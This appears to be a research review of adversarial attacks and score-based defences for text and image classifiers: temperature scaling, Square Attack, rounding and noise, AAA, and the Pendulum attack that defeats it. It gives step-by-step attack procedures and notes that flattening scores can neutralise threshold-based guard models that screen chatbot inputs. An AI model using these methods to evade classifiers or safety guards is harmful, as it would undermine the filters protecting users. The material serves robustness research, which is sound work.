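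Flattening was weak on film reviews but helped more on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. There it raised accuracy from 32% to 59% under TextFooler, from 42% to 71% under PWWS and from 46% to 76% under DeepWordBug. Sharpening raised all three to between 85% and 88%. Having more than two classes can't be the whole reason flattening did better on AG News, because on Twitter messages sorted into six emotions it raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.8% to 6.8%.

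A sharpened service may also reveal more information than these attacks used. Computers can represent much smaller differences between numbers near zero than between numbers near one, so when the probability of the correct class has rounded to 1, the probability of the wrong class may still change from 10⁻²⁰ on one query to 10⁻¹⁸ on the next. An attacker who receives both probabilities at full precision can track the wrong class's probability and largely restore the ranking.

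### How an attacker resets the temperature

If the service returns logits, the attacker can divide them by a temperature of their choosing, run an ordinary attack on the rescaled scores, and submit the resulting text to the service. Any text that fools the rescaled network also fools the original, since both give the same labels. Carlini and Wagner had used the same method with gradients, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied the logits by 10 to get past a defence for image classifiers.

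This assumes that the service acts on the top class. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) points out that, at a threshold of 50%, temperature scaling preserves the decisions of guard models, which screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs. A guard that blocked only text scoring above 90% would block nothing once its scores were flattened to 50.00007%.

Raina and colleagues tried two ways of finding the attacker's temperature. One uses Guo and colleagues' calibration method for the opposite purpose. The attacker collects the logits for some clean, labelled reviews and fits a temperature to them. This takes few queries, and the provider has little reason to be suspicious because the reviews are all ordinary.

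An attacker can also search for the temperature at which the attack works best. Accuracy under attack is high when the classifier's confidence is extremely high or extremely low, and lower in between, so a standard search can approach the minimum. The attacker compares T = 1 with T = 10 to see which direction helps, then narrows the range for up to ten rounds. Each temperature requires a full DeepWordBug attack on a validation set of about 1,070 reviews, which is slow, and a provider would be more likely to notice so many near-identical queries.

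| Version served | Attacker's temperature | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | none | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Sharpened | none | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Sharpened | fitted on clean data | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Sharpened | found by search | 17.8% | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| Flattened | none | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Flattened | fitted on clean data | 21.9% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
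| Flattened | found by search | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |

Either method removed nearly all the benefit of sharpening. Only the search worked against the flattened network, and the temperature it found with DeepWordBug was just as effective for TextFooler and PWWS.

Fitting failed on the flattened network because the fitted temperature was far from the right one. To undo a division by a million, the attacker needs a temperature of about one millionth. The fitted temperature must have been above 1, because fitting moved the average confidence even closer to 50%, to 50.00004%. Raina and colleagues suggest that the optimiser struggled because a flattened network needs a temperature between 0 and 1, whereas a sharpened one can use the whole range above 1.

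A simpler problem seems to be that the attacker's calibration has its own vanishing gradient. When the logits differ by only 0.000003, changing the temperature from 1 to 0.9 barely changes the likelihood of the correct labels, so the optimiser has almost no slope to follow. At the settings Raina and colleagues give (a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps), plain gradient descent starting at T = 1 would move the temperature by less than 0.0001 in total. The attacker could easily avoid this by trying 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on with the logits already collected, which would reach the right scale in about six attempts without another query.

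Both methods depend heavily on access to the logits. Dividing a logit by a million preserves nearly all its significant digits, so the attacker can multiply it back, but converting the result to a probability near 0.5 loses most of them. Raina and colleagues therefore show that an extreme temperature gives almost no protection once the attacker has the logits. They do not show that an attacker who gets only probabilities could recover as much.

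### Overconfidence by accident

Raina and colleagues came across the defence while adapting Danskin's Descent Direction, a form of adversarial training, from images to text. They noticed that it produced networks with an average confidence of 99.97%. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.5%, about three times that of the ordinary network, but fell to 18.4% after the attacker fitted a temperature.

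The overconfidence has been traced to gradient normalisation, a step that rescales every training update to the same length. Ordinary updates shrink as the network's errors on the training data disappear, but normalised ones don't, which presumably lets the logits keep growing. Adding the step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%, and fitting a temperature brought it back to 18.8%. A researcher who never changed the temperature could easily mistake the gain for a successful defence.

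Other common checks would not have exposed the problem as clearly. The Danskin network still classified 52.5% of the reviews correctly when it was tested on the texts that TextFooler had found by attacking the ordinary network. Platt scaling, a more flexible calibration method, left accuracy under TextFooler at 38.8% on average, with large differences between runs. Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness evaluation at least include a temperature fitted on clean data, but their own results show that this isn't enough for a flattened network.

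### Training text classifiers at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also claim that training at a high temperature T produces real robustness. Their method is close to the shortcut Katzir and Elovici used to reproduce defensive distillation, which was to train at a high T without a teacher and serve at T = 1. Training this way leaves the network overconfident, so its accuracy under attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker has fitted a temperature.

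The table shows the results for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, using gradient normalisation at both training temperatures.

| Attack | Trained at T = 1, recalibrated | Trained at T = 200, as served | Trained at T = 200, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 32.4% | 38.9% | 35.8% |
| TextFooler | 18.8% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| PWWS | 21.4% | 61.0% | 31.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.1% | 67.2% | 35.2% |

Recalibration removed most of the apparent gain in accuracy under attack. The gain fell from 38 percentage points to 8 under TextFooler, and from 46 to 14 under DeepWordBug. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by one point. The remaining gain is worth having, though the TextFooler result varied by several points between training runs.

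Training at a high temperature also gave much less consistent results on other data. For the six-emotion Twitter messages, training at T = 20 changed accuracy by less than 2 points under every attack. At T = 200, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.5% to 11.8%, but accuracy on clean messages fell from 92.7% to 85.7%. On AG News, training at T = 20 made the network easier to attack, and accuracy under TextFooler fell from 29.5% to 23.5%. When Raina and colleagues repeated this with about a tenth of the training articles, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 32.3% to 38.3%. The size of the training set evidently matters, but they don't know why.

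Their tentative explanation for the gains is that high-temperature training pushes the logits of the classes further apart, so an attacker has further to go before the label changes. That is not enough by itself, because larger logits may also move faster when the input changes. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, give a formula that includes both effects:

guaranteed radius = margin / (√2 × L)

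The radius is the L2 distance within which no change to the input can alter a correct label. L is the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the logits can change per unit of change in the input. If the margin and L both rise from 1 to 100, the radius stays the same. Dividing a trained network's logits by a temperature T at deployment scales the margin and L by the same factor, so it can't improve the guarantee. High-temperature training could improve it, but only if the margin grows faster than L. Chiron and colleagues control L directly during training, while Raina and colleagues measured only how far apart the logits were.

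Later work has not always checked how much of the gain survives recalibration. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) compared seven existing defences for text classifiers and a new one of their own. With DeBERTa on film reviews, training at T = 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%, far more than any of the adversarial training methods. But they ran the attacks with default settings and describe no recalibration. Raina and colleagues also trained DeBERTa at T = 10 on Rotten Tomatoes, and after recalibration got 23.2%, compared with 18.8% for training at T = 1. The two experiments' baselines differ, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but most of the 38-point improvement in Wang and Lin's benchmark probably comes from overconfidence.

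The paper's own method did slightly better, at 49.4%. It sets the temperature for each example to 10 plus half the entropy of the prediction. With two classes the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. An adjustment this small probably makes little difference.

### Training image classifiers at a high temperature

*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* makes a stronger claim about images. The study trained networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and attacked them at T = 1, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The two white-box attacks were 20-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. These are the results for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

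| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At T = 100, PGD barely reduced the network's accuracy, but Carlini and Wagner's attack, with the same budget, reduced it to 37%. The true accuracy under attack is therefore at most 37%, and probably lower, because this study's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack missed some adversarial examples. It left the undefended network with 19% accuracy, whereas PGD reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

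The paper argues that generating the attacks at T = 1 keeps the gradients from being weakened. For a network trained at T = 100, it weakens them, because softmax saturates as it does after defensive distillation. The jump from 0.56% to 91.09% between T = 10 and T = 30 also looks more like a numerical threshold than a gradual gain in robustness. Once the logit gap exceeds about 103, the probabilities of the wrong classes round to exactly zero in 32-bit floating point, leaving PGD with no gradient.

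The paper's own explanation is that a network trained at high temperature treats all the wrong classes as about equally distant, so an untargeted attack has no clear direction to follow. The supporting evidence is a set of examples in which PGD barely changes the logits, but this would also happen if the gradient were zero.

They accept that targeted attacks still succeed, and they exclude attacks that select their own target class, such as FAB and those using Croce and Hein's DLR loss. These are the attacks best suited to the problem. FAB follows differences between logits, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't affect its result. It also doesn't matter to the user of a classifier whether the attacker had a particular wrong answer in mind. If a targeted attack can make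 the network label a cat as a dog within the budget, the network isn't robust at that image.

The study does not rule out gradient masking, because it reports no results for AutoAttack, black-box attacks or PGD with rescaled logits, the simple check that Croce and Hein had used.

The same study also added a temperature to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a smaller result that is harder to dismiss. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at T = 1 to 49.16% at T = 70, while clean accuracy fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. The training used the temperature only for clean images and kept T = 1 for attacked ones, which should limit how far the logits can grow. But PGD was the only attack used here, so some of the 6.5-point gain may still be due to masking.

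## Square Attack against a fixed temperature

The text attacks that Raina and colleagues tested use confidence to rank every word before changing any. Square Attack, the random-search attack in AutoAttack, uses an image classifier's scores only to check, after each query, whether the margin is lower than the best so far. A fixed temperature doesn't change the result of that check, so flattening the scores can stop the attack only if something else, such as rounding or noise, destroys the small differences that remain.

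### How Square Attack works

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) adapts one of the simplest search methods in optimisation to image networks. With an L-infinity budget of ε, the attack runs as follows.

1. Add vertical stripes, one pixel wide, to the image. Each stripe raises or lowers each colour channel by the full budget ε, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, shift the whole square up or down by 2ε, then clip the result so that no value is further than ε from the original.
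3. Query the classifier with the new image and compute the margin.
4. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the square. Otherwise discard it. Go back to step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

After clipping, nearly every pixel value is exactly ε above or below the original, so the attack uses almost its whole perturbation budget at every step. The first squares cover 5% of the image, and the attack halves this area on a fixed schedule. On a 32-by-32-pixel image, the side of the square shrinks from 7 pixels to 1 over the first 2,000 queries of a 10,000-query run.

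The square shape matters because convolutional networks process an image in small square patches, and a square contains more whole patches than any other shape of the same area. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the attack took 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels independently, and 73 when it changed squares, shifting each colour channel by a single amount. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

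With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of images across three ImageNet networks and needed 31 to 197 queries on average. Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, failed on 1.4% to 3.4% and averaged 394 to 957 queries. On VGG-16, one of the three networks, Square Attack needed a median of one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images.

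### Why a fixed temperature does not reverse a comparison

Suppose adding a square to the cat photograph changes its logits from 4, 3 and 1 to 3.9, 3.1 and 1. The table shows the margin in probabilities before and after the change, which the attacker would compute from the scores the service returns.

| Scores returned | Margin before | Margin after | Square Attack's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.446 | 0.366 | keep |
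| T = 100 | 0.00336 | 0.00269 | keep |
| T = 100, three decimals | 0.004 | 0.002 | keep |
| T = 100, two decimals | 0.01 | 0.01 | discard |

Flattening makes the drop about 119 times smaller but does not remove it. Rounded to two decimals, both answers are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so the attack discards a useful change.

For margins in logits, the comparison survives at every temperature, and the proof is short. Let y be the current class and define

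m(x) = z_y(x) − maxₖ≠y zₖ(x)

Dividing every logit by a positive T divides the largest rival logit by T as well, so the margin becomes m(x)/T. For two images x and x′, the difference between the margins is then

m(x′)/T − m(x)/T = (m(x′) − m(x)) / T

which has the same sign as m(x′) − m(x). An attacker who receives probabilities can recover the same margin from their logarithms. The proof covers sharpening as well as flattening. It does require the same T for both queries, and it says nothing about defences that reverse comparisons on purpose, such as those of Fu and colleagues and of Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*.

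### When confidence changes order

An attacker who tracks only the top-class confidence has no such guarantee. Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example in which one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. The first input has the higher confidence at T = 1 (0.576 against 0.512), but the second does at T = 3 (0.428 against 0.411). The logit margins are 1 and 0.1, and their order is the same at every temperature.

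The reason is that confidence depends on every rival class. If rⱼ is the exponential of class j's logit minus the top logit, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ rⱼ^(1/T))

As T rises, a distant class contributes more to the sum. The first input has two rivals at a moderate distance, while the second has one very close and one far away, which adds little to the sum at T = 1. With two classes, the sum has only one term, so changing T cannot change the order of the inputs.

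Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare, since the sums for two inputs have to be equal at some temperature for their order to change. They were thinking of calibration, where T usually stays fairly close to 1. Between T = 1 and T = 100 there is much more room for two inputs to change places. When T is very large, the confidence is approximately

(1/K) × (1 + (top logit − average logit) / T)

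where K is the number of classes. At that point the attacker is measuring the top class's lead over the average class, and the label depends on its lead over the nearest rival. If a square moves the cat photograph's logits from 4, 3 and 1 to 4, 3.3 and 0.5, dog has come closer and the change is worth keeping. At T = 1 the confidence in cat falls from 0.705 to 0.655, but at T = 100 it rises from 0.33778 to 0.33799. An attack that sees only this one number would discard the square.

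Flattening gives some protection when a service returns only the top score. If it also returns the second score, the attacker can recover the logit margin by taking logarithms. With three or more classes, temperature can also change which of two sets of logits has the larger probability margin. Logits of 1, 0 and 0 give a smaller probability margin than 0.9, 0 and −5 at T = 1 (0.364 against 0.421) but a larger one at T = 100 (0.00334 against 0.00305). In this case the flattened scores are more useful to the attacker, because their margins are in the same order as the logit margins.

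### Rounding the scores

How much rounding hides depends on the temperature. When T is large, one unit in the last of D printed decimals corresponds to a change in a logit of roughly

K × T × 10⁻ᴰ

With three classes at T = 100, rounding the probabilities to two decimals hides logit changes of up to about 3, while rounding to six decimals hides almost nothing. With a thousand classes at the same temperature, logit changes of 0.1 are visible only with at least six decimals. If the service returns full 32-bit numbers for three classes, T must be about a million to hide a change of 0.1.

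Rounding replaces the slope that the attacker wants to descend with a staircase. Suppose the attacker gradually lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit by equal amounts, at T = 100 and with two decimals. The printed scores stay at 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 until the logit margin has fallen from 1 to about 0.65. Dog then changes to 0.34, and nothing else happens until the label changes. A large square might cross that step in a single query, while a series of small ones would look useless. (This is also the one situation where the exact accept rule matters. Andriushchenko and colleagues keep a square only if the margin is strictly lower, so the attack stays put on a flat stretch. Dashtbani and colleagues describe random search with "lower or equal", and that version would wander across it.)

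Rounding can hide a lot from the attack even without flattening, as it probably did for the sharpened text classifiers. When confidences are rounded to two decimals, a two-class network reports a confidence of 1.00 whenever its logit gap exceeds about 5.3, so the attack gets no guidance until the gap falls below that.

Direct tests of rounding as a defence against score-based attacks are hard to find, so this analysis rests on arithmetic and does not give a measured success rate. An attacker could adapt by using larger squares, by accepting changes that leave the rounded score the same, or by searching for inputs near points where a printed digit changes. Each such point works somewhat like the boundary between two labels, so coarse scores still reveal more than the label alone.

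Honest users who rank inputs by confidence would also notice the loss. Rabanser and Papernot point out that grouping scores into a few coarse values destroys the order within each group, so the choice between tied inputs becomes effectively random. They bound the resulting loss by the largest fraction of inputs that share a score. At T = 100 with two decimals, most inputs could easily share one score.

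### Attacks that estimate gradients

Gradient estimators use the size of the difference between two scores, while random search uses only its sign. As Javeri and colleagues point out, an error therefore misleads random search only if it flips that sign.

Flattening alone doesn't necessarily stop a gradient estimator either. With exact scores, it shrinks the estimate but roughly preserves its direction. An attack that moves by a fixed multiple of the estimate will take steps that are far too short, but the attacker can increase the multiple. An attack that uses only the sign of each component, such as ZO-signSGD, doesn't need that correction.

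Rounding does more harm because an estimator has to take small steps to approximate a slope. Suppose a step changes the cat photograph's logit margin by 0.002, a hundredth of the change in the table. At T = 100, the probability margin changes by about 0.0000067. Rounded to four decimals, the two answers are usually identical, so the estimate is zero. Occasionally the step crosses a rounding boundary, and the printed difference of 0.0001 is about fifteen times too large. A larger step reduces the problem but gives a worse approximation wherever the surface is curved. Square Attack avoids this trade-off because it does not estimate a slope and changes each pixel it modifies by as much as the budget allows.

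Andriushchenko and colleagues tested something close to flattening when they attacked networks trained with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 37.3% after Bandits, 65.7% after SignHunter and 2.6% after Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 27.7%, 13.2% and 7.2%. SignHunter, like Square Attack, relies on signs instead of estimated slopes, yet it left accuracy higher on both datasets, so the choice of what to propose evidently matters at least as much as the rule for accepting it. Logit squeezing also changes the network itself, which a temperature at deployment does not.

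Unlike a fixed temperature, noise can flip the sign. Dashtbani and colleagues attacked networks that add random noise to the logits or to the input, again with a budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. The table shows attack success rates, and NES is the gradient estimator of Ilyas and colleagues.

| Network and data | Noise | NES | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | none | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
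| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | on the logits | 87.4% | 51.1% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | on the input | 88.4% | 54.9% | 79.0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | on the logits | 79.7% | 25.0% | 95.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | on the logits | 78.4% | 82.3% | 87.8% |

On ResNet-18, noise hurt Square Attack more than it hurt NES, whereas on VGG-16 it hardly hurt Square Attack. So attacks that only compare scores do not reliably cope better with noise. One likely reason for the poor result on ResNet-18 is that the attack stores the best margin it has measured. If noise once gives a mediocre image an excellent margin, every later candidate has to beat that margin. NES averages over many directions, so a single bad reading affects it less.

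Attackers can also use averaging to reduce the effect of a defence's random noise. In a separate test on ResNet-18 with 1,000 steps per image, sending each query ten times and averaging the outputs raised Square Attack's success rate from 56.5% to 69.9% against noise on the logits, and from 57.0% to 74.2% against the stronger of two levels of noise on the input. This method takes up to ten times as many queries.

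Flattening makes noise more effective if the defender adds the noise to the final probabilities, because the signal shrinks and the noise does not. In the example, an error of 0.001 is negligible compared with the drop of 0.080 at T = 1, but larger than the drop of 0.00067 at T = 100. Flattening does not help if the defender adds the noise to the logits before dividing them by T, because the division shrinks the noise along with the signal.

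### Optimising from comparisons alone

Mathematicians have studied how much slower a search becomes when it can only use comparisons, as when an attacker can learn only which of two inputs has the lower margin. They mostly had human judges in mind, since people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give each a score.

*Adapting Zeroth Order Algorithms for Comparison-Based Optimization* (Slavin, 2022) defines a "Comparison Only" property for algorithms that use function values only to find the smallest in a finite set or to sort a list. Any such algorithm can run on a comparison oracle, which reports only which of two points has the lower value. If the algorithm evaluates m points per step, finding the smallest takes at most m − 1 comparisons, and sorting them by Slavin's method takes at most m². Square Attack has the property and needs one comparison per step, between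 the new image and the best so far. Finite-difference gradient estimators lack it because they need the size of the difference. The result assumes nothing about the shape of the function, but it also doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will make progress.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search drives the gradient towards zero, at a rate of 1/√T after T steps (T is not a temperature here). They assume that the function is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and they ignore the perturbation budget. The proof applies to a slower variant of the attack that picks the direction of change separately for every value in the square, and doesn't cover the squares that the attack actually uses.

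*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) uses rankings of several inputs at once. These rankings order the inputs by a single score, not the classes within one answer. The paper's algorithm, ZO-RankSGD, repeats four steps.

1. Make m randomly perturbed copies of the current point.
2. Ask for the best k of them, in order.
3. Turn the answer into pairwise comparisons. With m = 5 and k = 3, there are nine.
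4. For each pair, subtract the better perturbation from the worse one, average the results, and step in the opposite direction.

If the function is twice differentiable with limited curvature and a lower bound, and the rankings are correct, the smallest expected gradient after T steps shrinks in proportion to √(d/T), where d is the number of variables. A longer ranking makes each step less noisy. Increasing m alone helps only up to a point, because comparisons that share an input are not independent, and part of the remaining error shrinks only as k grows.

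Optimising from comparisons alone, without the numerical values, can take surprisingly few extra queries. In *Acceleration Exists! Optimization Problems When Oracle Can Only Compare Objective Function Values*, Lobanov, Gasnikov and Krasnov (2024) adjust one variable at a time and find its best value by repeated comparisons. Their method needs only a logarithmic factor more queries than the corresponding method with exact derivatives, provided there is a limit on how fast the slope in each variable can change. For strongly convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, they also obtain a faster, accelerated version.

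Their result allows wrong comparisons as long as the error in the difference between two values stays below a fixed limit. To reduce the gradient to a size of ε (here a target accuracy, not a perturbation budget), that error must be at most about ε². Rounding error is bounded in this way. With D decimals, each score is off by at most half a unit in the last place, so the difference between two margins is off by at most 2 × 10⁻ᴰ. For the cat photograph at T = 100, two decimals give a maximum error of 0.02, about six times the entire margin, which makes the guarantee useless. Six decimals reduce the maximum error to 0.000002.

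Ye (2025), in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm*, allows the function itself to be random. The algorithm ranks N perturbed points, averages the perturbations of the best quarter, subtracts the average for the worst quarter, and steps in that direction. For smooth functions whose random gradients have a bounded mean square, the number of queries needed to bring the gradient down to ε grows as d/ε². If the function is also strongly convex, getting within ε of the minimum takes a number proportional to d/ε. Both match the best known results for methods that see the numbers. (Ye also assumes that the random gradients never become too small, but uses this only to choose the size of the perturbations.)

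Ye's result assumes that all N points in a ranking share the same random draw. A classifier that adds fresh noise to every answer breaks that assumption, so the result doesn't show that noisy defences are as weak against rankings as against full scores. Slavin's experiments with an oracle that gives the wrong answer 10% or 30% of the time are closer to that situation, and the choice of algorithm mattered a great deal in them. On a simple function of 200 variables, SCOBO, a method designed for comparisons, held up well, while two methods converted from ordinary ones struggled.

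None of these guarantees applies directly to an attack. Many image networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, and the margin also has kinks wherever the highest-scoring incorrect class changes. The attacker has to stay within a budget, and needs only a point where the margin is negative, not one where the gradient vanishes. Still, the theory makes it unlikely that hiding the size of score differences would, by itself, greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs.

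### When rankings carry more than signs

Square Attack compares each new image only with the best one so far. If the flattened scores have enough digits, an attacker could instead rank all the images in a batch. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*, work out when the extra comparisons help find the direction of the gradient.

They query pairs of opposite points, x and −x, around the current input. Comparing the two points in a pair shows whether the function rises or falls in that direction. Comparisons between pairs are harder to use, because curvature may raise one pair more than another. Suppose two pairs lie along the axes of a plane, and their values increase in the order −x₂, −x₁, x₁, x₂. The signs show that the function rises along both axes. The second pair's values also lie on either side of the first pair's, so the function must rise at least as steeply along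 the second axis, however much curvature has shifted either pair. The full ranking therefore rules out a gradient pointing mostly along the first axis, which the signs alone would allow.

With signs alone, finding the gradient direction to within an angle ε in a single batch takes a number of queries proportional to d/ε. Adding comparisons between pairs reduces this to about d + √(d/ε), ignoring constants and logarithms. For an image with d = 3,072 values and ε = 0.1 radians, the number of queries falls from about 31,000 to about 3,200. The gain is mainly for attacks that send large batches in parallel, because an attacker who adapts each query to the last answer needs only about d × log(1/ε) comparisons anyway.

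The faster rate depends on a strict condition. Pan and colleagues assume that the function near the current point is the sum of a linear part and a part that has the same value at x and −x, which is true of any quadratic. Over all queries at a given distance, the second part must vary by no more than a small constant times ε/√d, relative to the change due to the linear part. Without a limit on curvature relative to the slope, even complete rankings have no general advantage over signs as the required precision increases.

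For a quadratic, the attacker can meet the condition by querying closer to the current image, since the relative variation shrinks with the distance. But closer queries also produce smaller differences in the scores, which are the first to disappear when a service flattens and rounds its scores.

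## Defences that reshape the scores

A fixed temperature leaves the order of any two logit margins unchanged, so Square Attack can still be used to find which of two images is closer to a change of label. To stop it, a defender has to make some of those comparisons wrong. The two main defences in this section do so by reporting a false margin. The false margin stays positive whenever the true one is positive, so the label stays the same.

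### A margin that runs backwards

Chen and colleagues call their defence Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA). It divides the range of logit margins into intervals of width τ and replaces each margin with a different value, usually from the same interval. For a true margin l, the midpoint of the interval is

a = (⌊l/τ⌋ + 1/2) × τ

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The reported margin r then follows one of two curves:

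linear: r = a − α × (l − a)

sine: r = l − α × τ × sin(π × (1 − 2(l − a)/τ))

The parameter α controls how strongly the curve reverses the true trend. Chen and colleagues set τ to 6 and use an α of 1 for the linear curve and 0.7 for the sine curve.

If an image has a true margin of 4, it falls in the interval from 0 to 6, whose midpoint is 3, so the linear curve gives a reported margin of 3 − (4 − 3) = 2. If the attacker then finds a square that lowers the true margin to 2, the reported margin becomes 3 − (2 − 3) = 4. Square Attack rejects this square because the reported margin rose from 2 to 4, even though the square halved the true margin.

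| True margin | Reported, linear | Reported, sine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.64 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.64 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.54 |

With the linear curve, the reported margin rises as the true margin falls across the whole interval, and a sudden drop at the edge offsets the rise. When the true margin falls from 6.1 to 5.9, the reported margin falls from 11.9 to 0.1. An ordinary attack accepts that step and then gets stuck, because nearly every further reduction in the true margin raises the reported one.

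The sine curve has no sudden drops. As the true margin falls from 6, the reported margin falls to a local minimum of 0.19 at a true margin of about 4.3. It then rises to a peak at a true margin of about 1.7 and falls again to zero. An ordinary attack that has reached the local minimum can escape only with a single step that takes the true margin from about 4.3 to almost zero.

### The calibrated temperature

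Changing the margin also changes the confidence that honest users see. AAA therefore adjusts all the logits together. Starting from the true logits, it takes 100 optimisation steps to minimise

|margin(z) − r| + β × |confidence(z) − c|

Here z is the list of altered logits, r is the false margin and c is a target confidence. The weight β, set to 5, balances the two aims. AAA gets c by calibrating the original logits with a temperature T. Chen and colleagues choose T on separate labelled images, running the whole procedure each time so that T suits the final outputs, and then keep it fixed. The temperature is used to set the target confidence and isn't meant to hide anything.

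On CIFAR-10, the linear version lowered the expected calibration error from 3.52% to 2.46%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 94.8%, and the optimisation added roughly 0.15 milliseconds per image.

The two aims can conflict. With ten classes, a logit margin of 5.9 forces the confidence to be at least 97.6%. An image with a true margin of 0.1, whose top two classes are almost tied, can't have both the margin that the linear curve requires and an accurate confidence. Calibration error is an average over clean test images, so it is a poor guide to altered images close to a change of label. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Javeri and colleagues added up the absolute changes in the class probabilities under the sine version. The total averaged 0.28 and reached 1.60 for one photograph, out of a possible 2.

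### Results against an ordinary attack

Chen and colleagues ran Square Attack on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and up to 2,500 queries. The attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.09%. Accuracy under attack was 67.44% for an adversarially trained network and 80.59% for the undefended network with linear AAA added. On ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, a WideResNet-50's accuracy under attack was 9.25% undefended, 51.11% with adversarial training and 62.51% with linear AAA.

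Extra queries hardly helped the attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with AAA fell to 81.36% after 100 queries, and the next 2,400 broke fewer than 1% of the images. Dashtbani and colleagues found much the same with the sine curve, where Square Attack's success rate was 44.0% with a limit of 1,000 queries and 46.2% with a limit of 10,000.

The comparison with adversarial training makes AAA look better than it is, because AAA, like sharpening, removes no adversarial examples. Its 80.59% holds only while the attacker relies on the reported margin.

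### Changing direction when stuck

An obvious way to attack the linear curve is to keep the squares that raise the reported margin. When Chen and colleagues tried this themselves, accuracy with linear AAA was 57.31% after 100 queries, well below the 78.30% that the adversarially trained network kept against 100 ordinary queries.

They proposed the sine curve as the remedy. Searching in the opposite direction left 76.41%, and searching in both directions left 76.69%. They also argued that real attackers don't know which defence they face, and would need queries and effort to find out.

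Those tests stopped at 100 queries, which was too early to expose the weakness of the sine curve. In 2026, Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues both described a tactic that works against it:

1. Keep changes that lower the reported margin, as usual.
2. After a set number of failures in a row, start keeping changes that raise it.
3. After the same number of failures, switch back, and continue until the label changes or the queries run out.

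Fu and colleagues switch after 23 failures, so they can switch at most four times in 100 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues, who call their version the Pendulum attack, switch after 5 or 10.

On the sine curve, the first phase takes the attack to the dip at 4.3. The second can take it up to the peak at 1.7, and the third down to zero, where the label changes. But the reported margin rises on both sides of the dip, so the attack may climb back towards larger true margins and have to come down again. These detours probably account for many of the queries the attack uses.

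Fu and colleagues tested the tactic on ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. On RegNet-Y, a convolutional network, the tactic lowered accuracy under attack from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear curve and from 61.7% to 41.5% with the sine curve. On a WideResNet-50, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 22.2% with the linear curve and from 52.4% to 36.8% with the sine curve. On both networks, the linear curve was better against an attacker who never changes direction but much worse against one who does.

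In experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Dashtbani and colleagues found that the Pendulum attack, limited to 10,000 queries, did more damage to the sine curve.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 45.80% | 115 |
| Pendulum, switching after 5 failures | 74.88% | 2,370 |
| Pendulum, switching after 10 failures | 81.42% | 2,946 |

The averages count only the images that each attack broke. If the easier images still took about 115 queries each, the ones that only the Pendulum attack could break took about 6,600. A service that limited customers to 1,000 queries would therefore have stopped many of these attacks, though not all. When Javeri and colleagues ran the Pendulum attack with that limit against a vision transformer protected by sine AAA, the success rate rose from 26.74% to 40.53%.

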